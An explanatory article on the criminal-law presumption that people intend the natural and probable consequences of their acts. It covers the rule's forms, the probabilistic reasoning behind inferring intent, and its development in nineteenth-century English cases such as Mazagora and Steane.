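# The presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts

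## What the presumption says and the terms it depends on

The presumption that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts is a rule of criminal evidence in England, the United States and other countries whose law descends from the English common law. The prosecution proves what the defendant did and what usually results from such an act, and the jury infers intent from those facts. Some versions of the rule only permit the jury to make this inference, while others require it.

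Judges have worded the rule in many ways. In an instruction later reviewed by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Francis v. Franklin* (1985), a Georgia judge told jurors that a person "is presumed to intend the natural and probable consequences of his acts". A Montana judge used "the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts", and a federal judge in a price-fixing trial used "the necessary and natural consequences of his acts". The U.S. Supreme Court quoted the Montana and price-fixing instructions in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), which largely barred mandatory presumptions of intent from American criminal trials. The California Supreme Court has used "natural, probable and usual consequences". Handler (2024), in *Criminal Intent in Nineteenth-Century England*, found that early treatises already varied among "immediate", "natural", "probable" and "necessary".

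The adjectives are not interchangeable. Suppose a tenant pushes a heavy flowerpot off her balcony above a busy street, and it kills a man walking below. The pot's fall was a necessary consequence of the push, since nothing else could have happened. Hitting somebody was a probable consequence if the pavement was crowded, but not a necessary one, because the pot could have landed between people. A rule about "probable" consequences therefore covers more than a rule about "necessary" ones, and Handler also notes this difference in the early English cases. The word "voluntary" adds a separate requirement. If the tenant had fainted against the pot, there would be no act of hers from which to infer anything.

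The wordings all appeal to common expectation. A natural and probable consequence is a result that an ordinary person would expect to follow from an act done in the known circumstances. A result can therefore meet the definition even if the tenant herself did not expect it.

Courts wanted the rule because intent is an element of many crimes, meaning the prosecution must prove it to get a conviction, and because nobody can observe it. Neighbours can describe the push, the crowd and which way the tenant was looking. Unless she confesses or told somebody her plan beforehand, the jury has to work out what she intended from what she did.

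A killer's intention can determine the offence and the sentence, even when the act and the death are the same. The Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation by the official law-reform body for England and Wales, proposes that a killer who intended to kill would be guilty of first-degree murder and receive a mandatory life sentence. One who intended only serious injury would be guilty of second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life.

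### What the tenant may have had in mind

The tenant has direct intention if she acts in order to cause the death. For example, she sees a man she hates, waits until he is underneath, and pushes. The odds do not matter, so even if she lives on the ninth floor and expects to miss, she still intends his death if she pushes in order to hit him.

The case is different if she wants only to destroy the pot, which she has insured for more than it is worth, and a carnival crowd is packed below. She would be glad if the pot missed everyone, but she knows it will hit someone. This is oblique intention, which means acting for another purpose while knowing that a result is virtually certain to follow. The phrase "virtual certainty" comes from the direction that English judges give in the rare murder trials where the defendant may have had some other purpose. The House of Lords, then the highest court,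 considered that direction in *R v Woollin* (1998).

American terminology is different. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to draw on, distinguishes people who act "purposely", with the result as their "conscious object", from people who act "knowingly", aware that the result is "practically certain". It defines "intentionally" to mean "purposely". The carnival tenant would therefore kill knowingly but not intentionally under the Code, while an English jury could find that she intended to kill.

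The presumption is therefore ambiguous, because "intend" may cover purpose, knowledge or both. The U.S. Supreme Court has described intent as traditionally "a bifurcated concept", covering either purpose or knowledge. They require different proof. A death in a crowded street is good evidence that the tenant knew somebody would die, but much weaker evidence that she was trying to kill.

Recklessness requires less than either. The tenant is reckless if, on an ordinary afternoon with gaps between the pedestrians, she sees that she might hit someone and pushes the pot anyway. The Code defines a reckless person as one who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. If the pot had caught fire beside her sleeping child, she might be justified in shoving it over the edge despite some danger to the people below,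 and then she would not be reckless.

Oblique intention and recklessness differ in degree, but in England the difference can decide whether a killing is murder or manslaughter. According to a summary of *Woollin* by the directory Expert Witness, the trial judge blurred the boundary between them by using the phrase "substantial risk" to the jury.

If the tenant never thought about the street, she is at most negligent. Negligence depends on whether she should have been aware of the risk, and the *Model Penal Code* also requires that her failure to notice it be a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

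Foresight is the actor's own awareness, when acting, that a result will or may follow. Less of it is required further down this scale. Oblique intention requires foresight of a virtual certainty, recklessness requires foresight of a risk, and negligence requires none. A court applies a subjective test when it asks what the tenant in fact foresaw or intended, and an objective test when it asks what an ordinary person in her place would have foreseen. Under the presumption, the jury starts with the objective question of what an ordinary person would expect and ends with a subjective finding about what the tenant intended. Most disputes over the rule concern how a court can justify that inference.

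### Basic facts, presumed facts and the two burdens

Lawyers call the starting point of a presumption the basic fact and its end point the presumed fact. The basic fact is the one that the prosecution proves. The presumed fact is the one that the law then allows or requires the jury to find. (The U.S. Supreme Court, in *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), used "elemental" for a presumed fact that is also an element of the crime.)

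In the tenant's case, the basic fact is that she pushed the pot voluntarily and that a death was the natural and probable consequence. The presumed fact is that she intended a death. The prosecution must prove both parts of the basic fact, however strong the presumption is. If the jurors think that a gust of wind blew the pot down, or that the street was so empty that nobody would have expected it to hit anyone, the presumption does not apply.

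The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the jury of the point to the required standard. In a criminal trial the prosecution ordinarily carries both burdens for every element, and the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose the tenant testifies that she believed the police had closed the street. If she has only a burden of production on intent, that testimony meets it, whether or not anyone believes her. If she has the burden of persuasion, she has to convince the jurors, commonly that her account is more likely true than not.

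Failing to produce evidence also has different consequences for the two sides. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Sandstrom*, if the prosecutor fails to meet the burden of production, the judge directs an acquittal. No American judge may direct a conviction because a defendant offers no evidence, so the case still goes to the jury, which hears the judge's instruction on the presumption.

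### The four strengths of the rule

A permissive inference is a conclusion that the jury may, but need not, draw from the basic fact. A mandatory presumption is a conclusion that the jury must draw from that fact, either always or unless the defendant rebuts it. Mandatory presumptions come in three grades, according to what, if anything, is enough to rebut them.

| Strength | What the judge tells the jury | What the tenant must do |
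|---|---|---|
| Permissive inference | You may find that she intended the death, because it was the natural and probable consequence of what she did. You do not have to. | Nothing. She may offer evidence, or simply argue that the inference is weak. |
| Presumption shifting the burden of production | You must find that she intended the death, unless there is some evidence that she did not. | Put forward some evidence. The prosecution must then prove intent in the usual way. |
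| Presumption shifting the burden of persuasion | You must find that she intended the death, unless she convinces you that she did not. | Convince the jury, commonly on the standard of more likely than not. |
| Conclusive presumption | You must find that she intended the death once you are sure of the basic fact. | No evidence about her intent can help. She can only contest the basic fact. |

The grades lead to different results when jurors cannot decide about intent. Suppose they think the tenant's story about the closed street is exactly as likely to be true as false. If the judge gave them a permissive inference, they must acquit her of intentional killing, since a reasonable doubt about intent is a reasonable doubt about an element of the crime. They must also acquit if the presumption shifted only the burden of production, because her testimony has met that burden. If it shifted the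 burden of persuasion, they must find against her on intent, because evenly balanced evidence means she has not convinced them. Under a conclusive presumption, they must find intent even if they believe her whole story.

The two weakest forms can be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Ulster County* the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a presumption which "any" evidence will rebut may have no more impact than a permissive inference. They still differ when the defence offers no evidence. Jurors given a permissive inference may look at the push and the crowd, decide that they are not sure, and acquit, whereas jurors who took a production-shifting presumption literally would think they could not.

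A conclusive presumption differs from the others because it in effect changes the crime. If intent follows automatically from the natural and probable consequence, the prosecution never needs to prove intent, and the offence becomes causing death by an act that an ordinary person would expect to kill. A tenant who was merely careless could be guilty of it. The U.S. Supreme Court, quoting one of its own earlier decisions, said that such a presumption "would effectively eliminate intent as an ingredient of the offense". English law came close to that position in *DPP v Smith* (1960), where the House of Lords treated the ordinary person's foresight as the defendant's intent.

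Readers often cannot tell from the sentence alone which strength a judge has in mind. "The law presumes that a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts" contains no "may" and no "unless", and in *Sandstrom* the Court accepted that different jurors might take those words in any of the four ways. A clearer sample jury instruction, headed *Permissible Inference*, opens with "You may infer", which at least makes clear to jurors that the decision is theirs.

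Some judges have concluded that "presumption" is the wrong word. Lord Denning, an English appeal judge, held in a 1950 civil case that people who say a man "must" be taken to intend the natural consequences of his acts are mistaken: "there is no 'must' about it; it is only 'may'" (quoted in Alexi's *The presumption of intent in a civil case*). He considered the rule ordinary good sense, not a proposition of law. The High Court of Australia went further in *Smyth v The Queen* (1957). It referred to a "supposed presumption" and advised trial judges not to mention it at all where the crime requires a specific intent, because it is likely to mislead.

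### Two other rules with similar names

American criminal law has a "natural and probable consequences doctrine" that concerns accomplices. Suppose a friend carries the flowerpot up to the balcony for the tenant, knowing that she means to drop it on a neighbour's parked car. The neighbour runs out to save the car, and the tenant deliberately drops the pot on him instead, killing him. The friend helped only with the vandalism, but in states that apply the doctrine to such a case, he may be guilty of the killing if it was a natural and probable consequence of the vandalism.

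The doctrine makes the friend liable even if he did not intend the death, so proof that the killing horrified him is no defence. The presumption, by contrast, is a way of proving the intent of the person who acted, and unless the presumption is conclusive, a jury can still find that the intent was missing. English lawyers also treat the liability of accomplices as a separate subject. The Law Commission left it out of its 2026 homicide proposals on the ground that it applies across the whole criminal law.

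Foreseeability in tort, the branch of civil law under which people sue for compensation, is further away still. If the dead man's family sues the tenant for negligence, the court will ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm. A death from a falling flowerpot plainly was foreseeable. If the pot also cracked a hidden gas pipe, and the leak burned down a warehouse three streets away, the court might well find that loss too remote for her to have to pay for it. This test sounds like the one for a natural and probable consequence, and the two often give the same answer, but in a negligence claim foreseeability limits the damages. The tenant can owe the family full damages even if everyone accepts that she meant no harm.

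## How an outcome can be evidence of intent

The presumption combines two inferences, one from the result to foresight and another from foresight to intention. A death was obviously likely, which suggests that the tenant foresaw it. If she foresaw it and pushed the pot anyway, that suggests she intended it.

Lord Scarman, a judge in the House of Lords, separated two inferences in *R v Hancock and Shankland* (1986), where striking miners had pushed concrete off a bridge and killed the driver of a car taking another miner to work. He said jurors need to hear that the more probable a consequence was, the more likely it is that the defendant foresaw it, and that if he did foresee it, he is more likely to have intended it. The Court of Appeal quoted this advice in *R v Nedrick* (1986).

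A conclusion that depends on both inferences is less certain than either one. Suppose a juror is 90% confident that the tenant foresaw a death, and 80% confident that she intended it if she foresaw it. Nobody can intend a death without being aware that it might happen, so the juror's confidence that she intended it should be 90% of 80%, or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that she did not.

One trial judge, explaining to jurors why they had to infer intent, told them that there was "no X-ray machine which will produce a useful picture" of it. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher Duff collects such remarks and rejects the view of the mind behind them, that an intention is a private event outsiders can only guess at from bodily movements. He thinks we can ordinarily see people's intentions in what they do. He has a point about a stabbing in front of witnesses,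 who would hardly say they inferred foresight from the wound and purpose from the foresight. But the cases that trouble courts are those in which the same movements fit several purposes, so someone has to compare the possibilities.

### From a likely result to foresight

This inference relies on the generalisation that adults who are paying attention notice the obvious results of what they are doing. Duff points out that this is nearly true by definition, because an obvious result is one that any normal person would foresee. It leaves open whether the particular person was normal in this respect at the time, and Duff adds that it is then up to her to show that she was not. That is reasonable enough in everyday dealings, but in a criminal trial it comes close to relieving the prosecution of a burden of proof.

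Panic or youth can defeat the inference. In the House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith*, where the defendant said he had panicked when a policeman jumped onto his car, Lord Kilmuir allowed that one earlier case, about a girl of thirteen accused of murdering an infant, might favour asking what a defendant really foresaw. Children often understand what they are doing but not what it will lead to. Illness can put an adult in the same position. A tenant with advanced dementia, for example, may see the crowd but fail to connect it with the pot.

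A mistake does not impair the actor's reasoning. A tenant who believes that the police have closed the street can be calm and intelligent and still not expect to hit anyone. Her claim is also easier to check than a claim of panic, since someone can find out whether a notice in the lobby gave the wrong date.

Even when a result was nearly certain, there can be doubt about whether the person foresaw it. In the House of Lords case *R v Moloney* (1985), a 22-year-old soldier home on leave had killed his stepfather with a shotgun from about six feet away. Both men were drunk after a family party. They had raced to load their guns, the soldier had won, and by his account the stepfather then dared him to pull the trigger. He said he had not aimed and had never thought he might hurt anybody: "It was just a lark." Nobody at the trial disputed that the two were fond of each other.

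Lord Bridge thought the jury simply had to decide whether they were sure that the soldier realised the gun was pointing at his stepfather's head. If they were sure, he was guilty of murder. If he might not have realised this, he was guilty only of manslaughter, the verdict the Lords substituted. Nearly all the doubt in the case was about foresight, because if he had known where the gun was pointing, it would be hard to think of a reason for firing it other than to shoot his stepfather.

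When we cannot infer that a person foresaw a result, we usually cannot infer that they intended it. In *Nedrick* the Court of Appeal said that a man who did not appreciate that death or serious harm was likely "cannot have intended to bring it about". Taken literally, this is too broad, because the tenant on the ninth floor who aims at her enemy intends to hit him even though she expects to miss. It is safer to say that nobody can intend a result that never occurred to them.

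### From foresight to intention

The generalisation here is that people avoid results they do not want, at least when they can easily do so. If the tenant saw the man below and could have waited ten seconds, her failure to wait is evidence against her, but it shows only that she did not care enough about avoiding him to wait. She may have been aiming at him or in a hurry.

A different purpose can therefore defeat the inference. Duff discusses two examples that Lord Hailsham gave in *Hyam* (1974), a House of Lords case about a fatal arson. In the first, a surgeon operates although she knows that the patient will very probably die. It would be absurd to say that she intends the death, because the death would defeat the point of the operation. In the second, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money for its cargo. He may have nothing against the passengers, and might be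 pleased if they all somehow survived, but he knows that the explosion will kill them.

Neither of them has direct intention, but the bomber, like the tenant above the carnival crowd, has oblique intention. If an outcome was a side effect the actor accepted, we therefore cannot infer direct intention from it, however likely it was. We can still infer oblique intention, unless the actor foresaw the outcome as less than virtually certain.

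Nedrick's own case falls between the two examples. He had a grudge against a woman, poured paraffin through her letter box at night and set it alight, and her twelve-year-old son died. He told the police he did it "just to wake her up and frighten her." The trial judge had told the jury that he was guilty of murder if he knew that serious injury was highly probable. The Court of Appeal disagreed and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It said jurors could infer intention only if they were sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he had realised it.

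English judges have said that jurors may infer intention from foresight of a practically inevitable result, but also that intention differs from desire and from foresight. Duff finds this odd, because it is then hard to see what the jurors are inferring. The puzzle goes away if one separates two kinds of intention, though English judges have been slow to settle on such a clear distinction. Foresight of a virtually certain result already amounts to oblique intention, so jurors have nothing left to infer. Direct intention does require a further inference, that the person acted in order to bring the result about, which Duff regards as the central idea of intention.

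### The broadcasts in *R v Steane*

Duress is a harder test, because a person under duress foresees the result and acts deliberately, but may hate what he is doing. The defendant in *R v Steane* (1947) was a British actor who had moved to Germany in 1924, according to the National Archives' catalogue entry for *KV 2/624*, a file on him. When war broke out, the Germans arrested, assaulted and interned him, then told him to broadcast in English. He refused at first, and by his account gave in because he feared for his wife and children. In January 1947 a London jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy "with intent to assist the enemy", and he received a three-year sentence.

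The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that a jury may infer intent from the natural consequences of an act. But if the evidence as a whole left "room for more than one view as to the intent", the prosecution had to prove the intent, and jurors who remained in doubt had to acquit. The trial judge had not properly explained to the jury why the threats mattered. The jurors might have thought that, since a man must be taken to intend the natural consequences of his acts, Steane's evidence about his family was irrelevant.

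If the broadcasts had been too dull to help Germany, but the Gestapo had still left Steane's family alone, he would on his account have got everything he wanted. Helping Germany was a result of what he did to protect his family, but protecting them didn't depend on it.

One could object that he intended to help Germany because helping was his means of protecting them. People intend their means as well as their ends, and the Germans presumably wanted the broadcasts because they expected them to be useful. The reply is that his means was to read out what the Germans gave him, and that whether it helped Germany was their concern. Whether he intended to help therefore depends largely on how one describes his means, which is uncomfortable when the description decides whether a man goes to prison.

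Later judges were less willing to accept that a person acting under duress lacked intent. In 1975 the House of Lords considered the case of Lynch, who drove members of the IRA to and from the place where they killed a policeman, and who said they would have shot him if he had refused. As Duff recounts, the judges thought that he intended to assist the murder. Lord Morris said that a person in that position acts "most unwillingly but yet intentionally". On this approach, duress might excuse an act without showing that the person lacked intent.

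An example from Lord Bridge in *Moloney* also seems to count against Steane. He said that a man who boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester intends to travel there, even if he is only escaping pursuit and Manchester is the last place he wants to be. Steane knew what his broadcasts were for. But the plane is almost sure to reach Manchester, while a radio talk may do nothing for a war effort. The regulation also required an act done "with intent to assist the enemy", and those words more naturally describe a purpose than a side effect that someone accepts.

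Steane's story has not held up as well as the court's reasoning. Rubin (2003), in *New Light on Steane's Case*, argued that new evidence, some of it from the British security service MI5, casts serious doubt on Steane's credibility and makes his wartime loyalty at least ambiguous. If he invented or exaggerated the threats, the broadcasts are much better evidence that he wanted to help Germany, because the main competing reason for making them is gone. But the jurors had to consider his explanation before they could reject it.

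### How far evidence moves the odds

Numbers make the role of competing explanations easier to see. All the figures in the flowerpot examples that follow are invented.

Suppose that of every 100 tenants who deliberately push a flowerpot off a balcony, 10 mean to injure somebody and 90 have another reason, such as insurance money, anger or a dare. If jurors know only that a tenant deliberately pushed a flowerpot off her balcony, the odds that she meant to injure somebody are 1 to 9. A witness then testifies that she looked down, waited until a man was underneath, and pushed. Suppose a tenant who means to injure somebody is 20 times as likely to do this as one who does not. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 9, so the probability that she meant to injure somebody is now 20 out of 29, or about 69%.

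Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such tenants, 100 mean to injure, and 80 of those wait for somebody to pass. Of the other 900, 36 happen to push just as somebody passes. The witness's description therefore fits 116 tenants, 80 of whom mean to injure.

So this tenant more likely than not meant to injure, but that is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. If juries convicted all 116 of intending injury, 36 of the convictions would be wrong. Courts do not put a percentage on the criminal standard, but if it were 95%, the evidence would have to be 171 times as likely to come from a tenant who meant to injure as from one who did not.

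More evidence can raise the probability of intent. Suppose the tenant had threatened the man a week earlier, and that such a threat is 10 times as likely from someone who means to injure. The odds become 200 to 9, a probability of about 96%. This holds only if the threat and the pause are independent evidence, so a second witness to the same pause would add much less.

The weak point in this calculation is the starting probability of intent. If half of all tenants who push flowerpots meant to injure somebody, the pause alone would raise that probability to about 95%. Nobody has counted how many tenants mean to do so, and a juror who has never thought about the question will still have some figure in mind, however vague.

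### Why a likely result may prove little

The injury can also be evidence of the tenant's purpose, but a likely injury is not always evidence of it. Suppose the street is packed for a carnival, and a falling pot hits somebody 95 times out of 100 whether or not she is aiming. After a hit, the odds that she was aiming are still 1 to 9, so the injury is no evidence that she meant to cause it.

On a quiet street, a tenant who aims at the only pedestrian might hit him 30 times out of 100, while a pot that nobody aimed might hit a passer-by once in 100. A hit is then 30 times more likely if she was aiming, so it raises the odds that she was from 1:9 to 30:9, or a probability of about 77%. An unlikely result can therefore be better evidence of purpose than a likely one.

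How strongly an outcome suggests intent depends on how well other explanations account for the same facts. Lord Scarman came close to saying this in *Hancock*, when he summed up the prosecution's case in a question that Duff quotes: what else could somebody who pushed such objects have intended but serious injury? The miners answered that they had meant to drop the concrete in the middle lane, away from the car, to frighten the men inside. If the jurors found that believable, the risk of hitting the car could not by itself show that the miners meant to injure anybody.

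What people do beforehand is often better than the result itself for distinguishing between explanations of that result. Before Mrs Hyam set fire to the house of a woman she saw as a rival, she made sure that her former lover was not inside. Two children died. In *Moloney* the House of Lords quoted Viscount Dilhorne's view, based partly on this precaution, that no reasonable jury could have doubted that she intended serious injury. The precaution is strong evidence that she knew the fire was dangerous, but weaker evidence against her claim that she only wanted to frighten the woman, since she would have wanted her former lover out of the house either way.

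The most damaging fact for the tenant might be that she could have smashed the pot on her balcony floor and claimed the same insurance. If a harmless method would have served her supposed purpose just as well, wanting the insurance money doesn't explain why she pushed the pot over the edge.

### Cases that come to light because somebody was hurt

Courts mostly see cases in which the pot hit someone. On the quiet street, 100 of every 1,000 tenants aim, and 30 of them hit somebody. The other 900 do not aim, and 9 of them hit somebody. The remaining 961 pushes only break a pot, and nobody is tried for them. About 4 pushes in 100 therefore injure someone, but a person who studies only the 39 case files will find an injury in every one, and may conclude that the danger was obvious and the tenant must have known about it.

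The files are also misleading about purpose. In 30 of the 39, or 77%, the tenant meant to injure. An investigator who starts from that 77% and then treats the injury in the latest case as further evidence of intent counts the injury twice, because a case is in the files only if someone was injured. Multiplying the odds by 30 again would raise them to 100 to 1, or 99%, with no new facts. To avoid this, the investigator can ask how often people do the same thing and nobody gets hurt.

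Hindsight causes a related mistake even in a single case. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the events had ended and asked everyone how likely each possible ending had been. People who knew an ending generally rated it as more likely than people who did not. Jurors always know the ending, and if they overestimate how obvious the danger looked from the balcony, they will also be too confident that the tenant saw it.

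### When people call a side effect intentional

Disapproval of an outcome may also affect whether people infer intent. For *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he does not care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he had helped it intentionally.

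Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 participants in *Many Labs 2* (2018), an international replication project. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the harm or help was intentional. The average was about 5.3 for harm and 2.2 for help.

The chairman has the same foresight and the same purpose in both versions. If "intentionally" requires purpose, he neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally. If knowing the result will follow is enough, he does both intentionally. The 82% may be right under the second definition, but neither definition explains why people answered differently in the two versions.

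One explanation is that people were really judging blame. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, and participants blamed him heavily for the harm but gave him little praise for the help. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, in *Intentional Action in Ordinary Language* (2004), argued that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like excusing him, though they may understand that profit was his only purpose. Knobe thought instead that whether a result is good or bad affects how people apply the concept of intentional action itself.

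Lord Cross had noticed something similar in *Hyam*. In his example, which Duff quotes, a man plants a bomb in a crowded street and does not care whether it hurts anyone. Lord Cross thought an ordinary person would say that the man did not injure people unintentionally, so he injured them intentionally, and therefore intended to injure them. He admitted that a logician might object that the word changes meaning along the way. Duff agrees that there are two meanings, and holds that people can bring about a result intentionally without acting in order to bring it about. Knobe's participants answered a question about "intentionally", so their answers do not show that they mistook the harm for the chairman's goal.

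That defends the participants, but it is less reassuring about jurors, who hear only the harmful version of the story in a murder trial. If their answer about what the tenant intended partly expresses how much they blame her, a horrifying death could make them readier to find intent even when the death fits an innocent explanation just as well.

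## How nineteenth-century English judges made the inference a rule

For most of the eighteenth century, English law did not require jurors to separate blame from intent. Handler found that statutes of the period described forbidden conduct in minute detail but used loose words such as "maliciously" and "feloniously" for fault. Henry Dagge, who published a tract on criminal law in 1772, thought these words meant that jurors should judge a person's "inducement" for an act along with the act itself, and decide whether it was criminal.

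The Coventry Act of 1670 prescribed death for anyone who lay in wait for another person and slit his nose or put out his eye, intending to maim or disfigure him. Intention was part of the offence, but the few reported cases that discussed it concentrated on the lying in wait, which already showed what the attacker intended. Murder required "malice aforethought". Although the phrase suggests a state of mind, Sir Michael Foster, a judge whose 1762 treatise became a standard authority, described it as circumstances that reveal "a heart regardless of social duty". The prosecution did not have to prove that the killer meant to kill.

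Trials were quick, and judges gave jurors little guidance. Since most felonies carried the death penalty, judges read the statutes narrowly and left jurors free to spare defendants they did not want hanged. Drunkenness was an accepted excuse.

### Why intention became a separate question

Lord Ellenborough's Act of 1803, named after the Lord Chief Justice, made a specific intention the main fault requirement for several capital offences. These included stabbing or cutting somebody with intent to kill, maim or cause grievous bodily harm (serious injury), and arson with intent to injure or defraud. The prosecution now had to prove an aim that was not always clear from what the defendant did.

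Courts had admitted defence lawyers to felony trials since the 1730s, but the lawyers began to appear in larger numbers only from the 1770s and could not make speeches to the jury until the Prisoners' Counsel Act of 1836. By the end of the 1830s, Parliament had abolished the death penalty for most crimes. With fewer lives at stake, judges had less reason to read statutes narrowly or to indulge sympathetic jurors. Many judges worried about violence and disorder, and they knew that newspapers would print what they said in court.

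Later lawyers traced the presumption to two cases. One was the 1811 case of William Farrington, who had set fire to a mill. Nobody could find a grudge that explained it, so the trial judge asked whether the prosecution needed evidence of intent beyond the fire itself. There was no criminal court of appeal, but a judge who was unsure of the law could reserve the question for the twelve common-law judges to decide together, and Farrington's judge did so. The twelve decided that no further evidence was needed, because a person who acts wilfully "necessarily intends that which must be the consequences of the act".

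John Dixon had supplied noxious bread to the children of the Royal Military Asylum. In 1814 his counsel sought a new trial, partly because the indictment did not say that he meant to harm them. Lord Ellenborough replied that, as "an universal principle", intention is "an inference of law" when the "probable consequence" of an act may be highly injurious.

His version went much further than the one in *Farrington* because it covered probable as well as necessary consequences. An "inference of law" also seems to leave the defendant no chance to show that he did not foresee the result. But Handler found that judges did not immediately apply the principle so strictly, and that treatises only began to present it as a general rule in the 1830s.

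### Forgery: Mary Mazagora and the Bank of England

Many forgery offences required an intent to defraud the person or institution named in the indictment. Accused forgers were often richer than other defendants and could afford lawyers, who argued that their clients had meant to cheat somebody else or nobody at all. Forged banknotes were also common. An article from the Victorian magazine *Household Words*, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, reports that between January 1812 and April 1818 Bank of England officers stamped "Forged" on 131,331 pieces of paper, most of them imitation one-pound notes.

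Passing forged notes was a capital crime, but the Bank sometimes let the accused plead guilty to possessing them instead. Mary England agreed to this in 1814, accepting fourteen years' transportation to avoid the risk of execution (London Record Society, 2007). Mary Mazagora, accused in Birmingham the following year, pleaded not guilty.

The indictment named the Bank as the intended victim. The jury found that Mazagora intended to defraud whoever might take the notes, but that defrauding the Bank "did not enter into her contemplation". Mr Justice Bayley doubted whether a court should infer an intention she was unlikely to have had, and he reserved the point. The other judges held unanimously that she "must be taken to have intended to defraud the bank".

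According to a newspaper item transcribed in Convict Records' *Mary Mazagora*, the judge reprieved everyone condemned to death at those assizes, the periodic sessions for serious crime, except her and one other prisoner. But her final sentence was transportation for life, according to an index of banknote cases on British History Online.

If the jury was right, Mazagora had neither direct nor oblique intention towards the Bank, since both require some awareness of the result. The jurors had already worked out what she was thinking, so the presumption only replaced their answer with a more convenient one. This is defensible as policy, because a woman who knowingly spreads false money is hardly less guilty for being vague about who will bear the loss. But that is an argument for changing the offence, as Parliament later did by reducing the requirement to a general intent to defraud.

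Judges kept using the presumption in the meantime. In 1838 Charles Phillips, a well-known defence barrister, used his new right to address the jury to argue that his client had not meant to defraud the person named in the indictment. The trial judge, Baron Alderson, told the jurors that a man "must be taken to intend the consequences of his own acts". The judges, who by then numbered fifteen, approved. Handler notes a small cluster of similar rulings just after the 1836 Act, which suggests that judges were using the presumption to answer defence speeches.

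### Wounding: from grave robbers to drunken husbands

Judges were at first more cautious in cases of violence. Two grave robbers, Duffin and Marshall, cut a sexton who disturbed them. At their trial in 1818, nobody told the jury to presume that they intended the natural consequences of cutting him. The jury decided that they had done it only to avoid arrest, and the twelve judges overturned their convictions because the indictment alleged an intent to kill, disable or cause grievous bodily harm.

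An Act of 1837 abolished the death penalty for most assaults that did not kill, and allowed jurors who were not sure of the required intent to convict of common assault instead. Defence counsel routinely asked for this lesser verdict, and jurors often gave it. Handler found that frustrated judges then began to use the presumption in wounding trials.

Judges also stopped accepting a further purpose as a defence. In *R v Bowen* (1841), a robber had wounded his victim. His counsel tried to use the presumption in his favour, arguing that the wounding resulted in the robbery, so he intended only robbery. Mr Justice Coleridge told the jury to convict if the man intended grievous bodily harm, whatever his ultimate purpose. This is sensible and does not require a presumption, because a robber who injures somebody in order to rob him intends the injury as a means.

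The presumption played a larger part two years later, in the case of a would-be burglar who drugged a servant with opium. He only needed her asleep, so her death would have been a side effect. The judge told jurors that if the drug was likely to kill and the man was "indifferent" whether it did, they must treat him as contemplating the probable results. The judge was describing what is now called recklessness, but the charge required an intent to kill.

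Mr Justice Patteson's directions on attempted murder show how quickly the standard for proving intent could loosen. In 1838 he tried Thomas Cruse, who had assaulted a seven-year-old child while drunk. He told the jury to convict Cruse of attempted murder only if he had "a positive intention of murdering that child". They convicted him of common assault instead. In another attempted murder case in 1840, Patteson suggested that jurors could infer the intent if the assault would have been murder had the victim died, since everyone "must be taken to intend the necessary consequences of his own acts".

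This reasoning is flawed because a person who meant only serious injury was guilty of murder if the victim died, and so could satisfy Patteson's test without intending to kill. It is also odd to call death a necessary consequence when the victim survived.

### When judges allowed a rebuttal

Defendants most often answered the presumption by pleading drunkenness, and judges gradually restricted that plea. In *R v Monkhouse* (1849), a man had shot his father at point-blank range. Coleridge told the jury that drink could rebut the presumption only if it had taken away the man's "power of forming any specific intention". Other judges adopted the test, and in 1870 one told jurors that drink was no excuse unless the defendant was too drunk to know what he was doing.

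The test confuses being able to form an intention with having formed one. A drunk man who waves a knife about may be able to decide to stab his wife without having decided to. Once the judge had persuaded jurors that the defendant was capable of intent, he was presumed to have intended the natural consequences of his act. Handler connects this approach with a Victorian belief that drunkenness was a moral failing and that anyone could exercise restraint.

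Jurors did not always follow a judge's direction on the presumption. In 1877 Henry Janes was tried for stabbing his wife in the throat a few hours after a quarrel. Mr Justice Stephen, the leading judicial authority on criminal law, told the jury that "in law, as in common sense", a man must be taken to intend the natural consequences of his act, and that this act was clearly calculated to kill. The jurors found that Janes had been provoked and had intended only grievous bodily harm. Stephen sentenced him to twelve years' penal servitude, which Handler reads as a sign of the judge's displeasure.

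Judges were more favourable to other defendants. In 1839 Baron Maule told jurors trying Sir John Millbank, who was accused of stabbing a man in the neck, to consider "what kind of man this was". They acquitted him. In 1867 Joseph Inns, a boy of ten or eleven, shot a woman after announcing that he would blow her brains out. The judge asked the jury whether Inns might only have meant to frighten her and the gun had gone off by accident. Inns also went free.

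There were decent reasons to doubt that a small boy understood what he was doing. The baronet's case is harder to defend. Good character can make an intention to wound less likely, but it is weak evidence against intent when the accused has stabbed someone in the neck, and the judge might not have invited the jury to doubt the intent of a labourer who did the same.

### Murder without a weapon

Murder had its own presumption. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* were the best-known account of English law, wrote in 1769 that the law presumes every homicide malicious until the evidence shows otherwise. In practice, a murder conviction in the early nineteenth century usually depended on evidence of a weapon, threats or planning. If two men fought and one died from a punch, a jury would normally find the other guilty of manslaughter.

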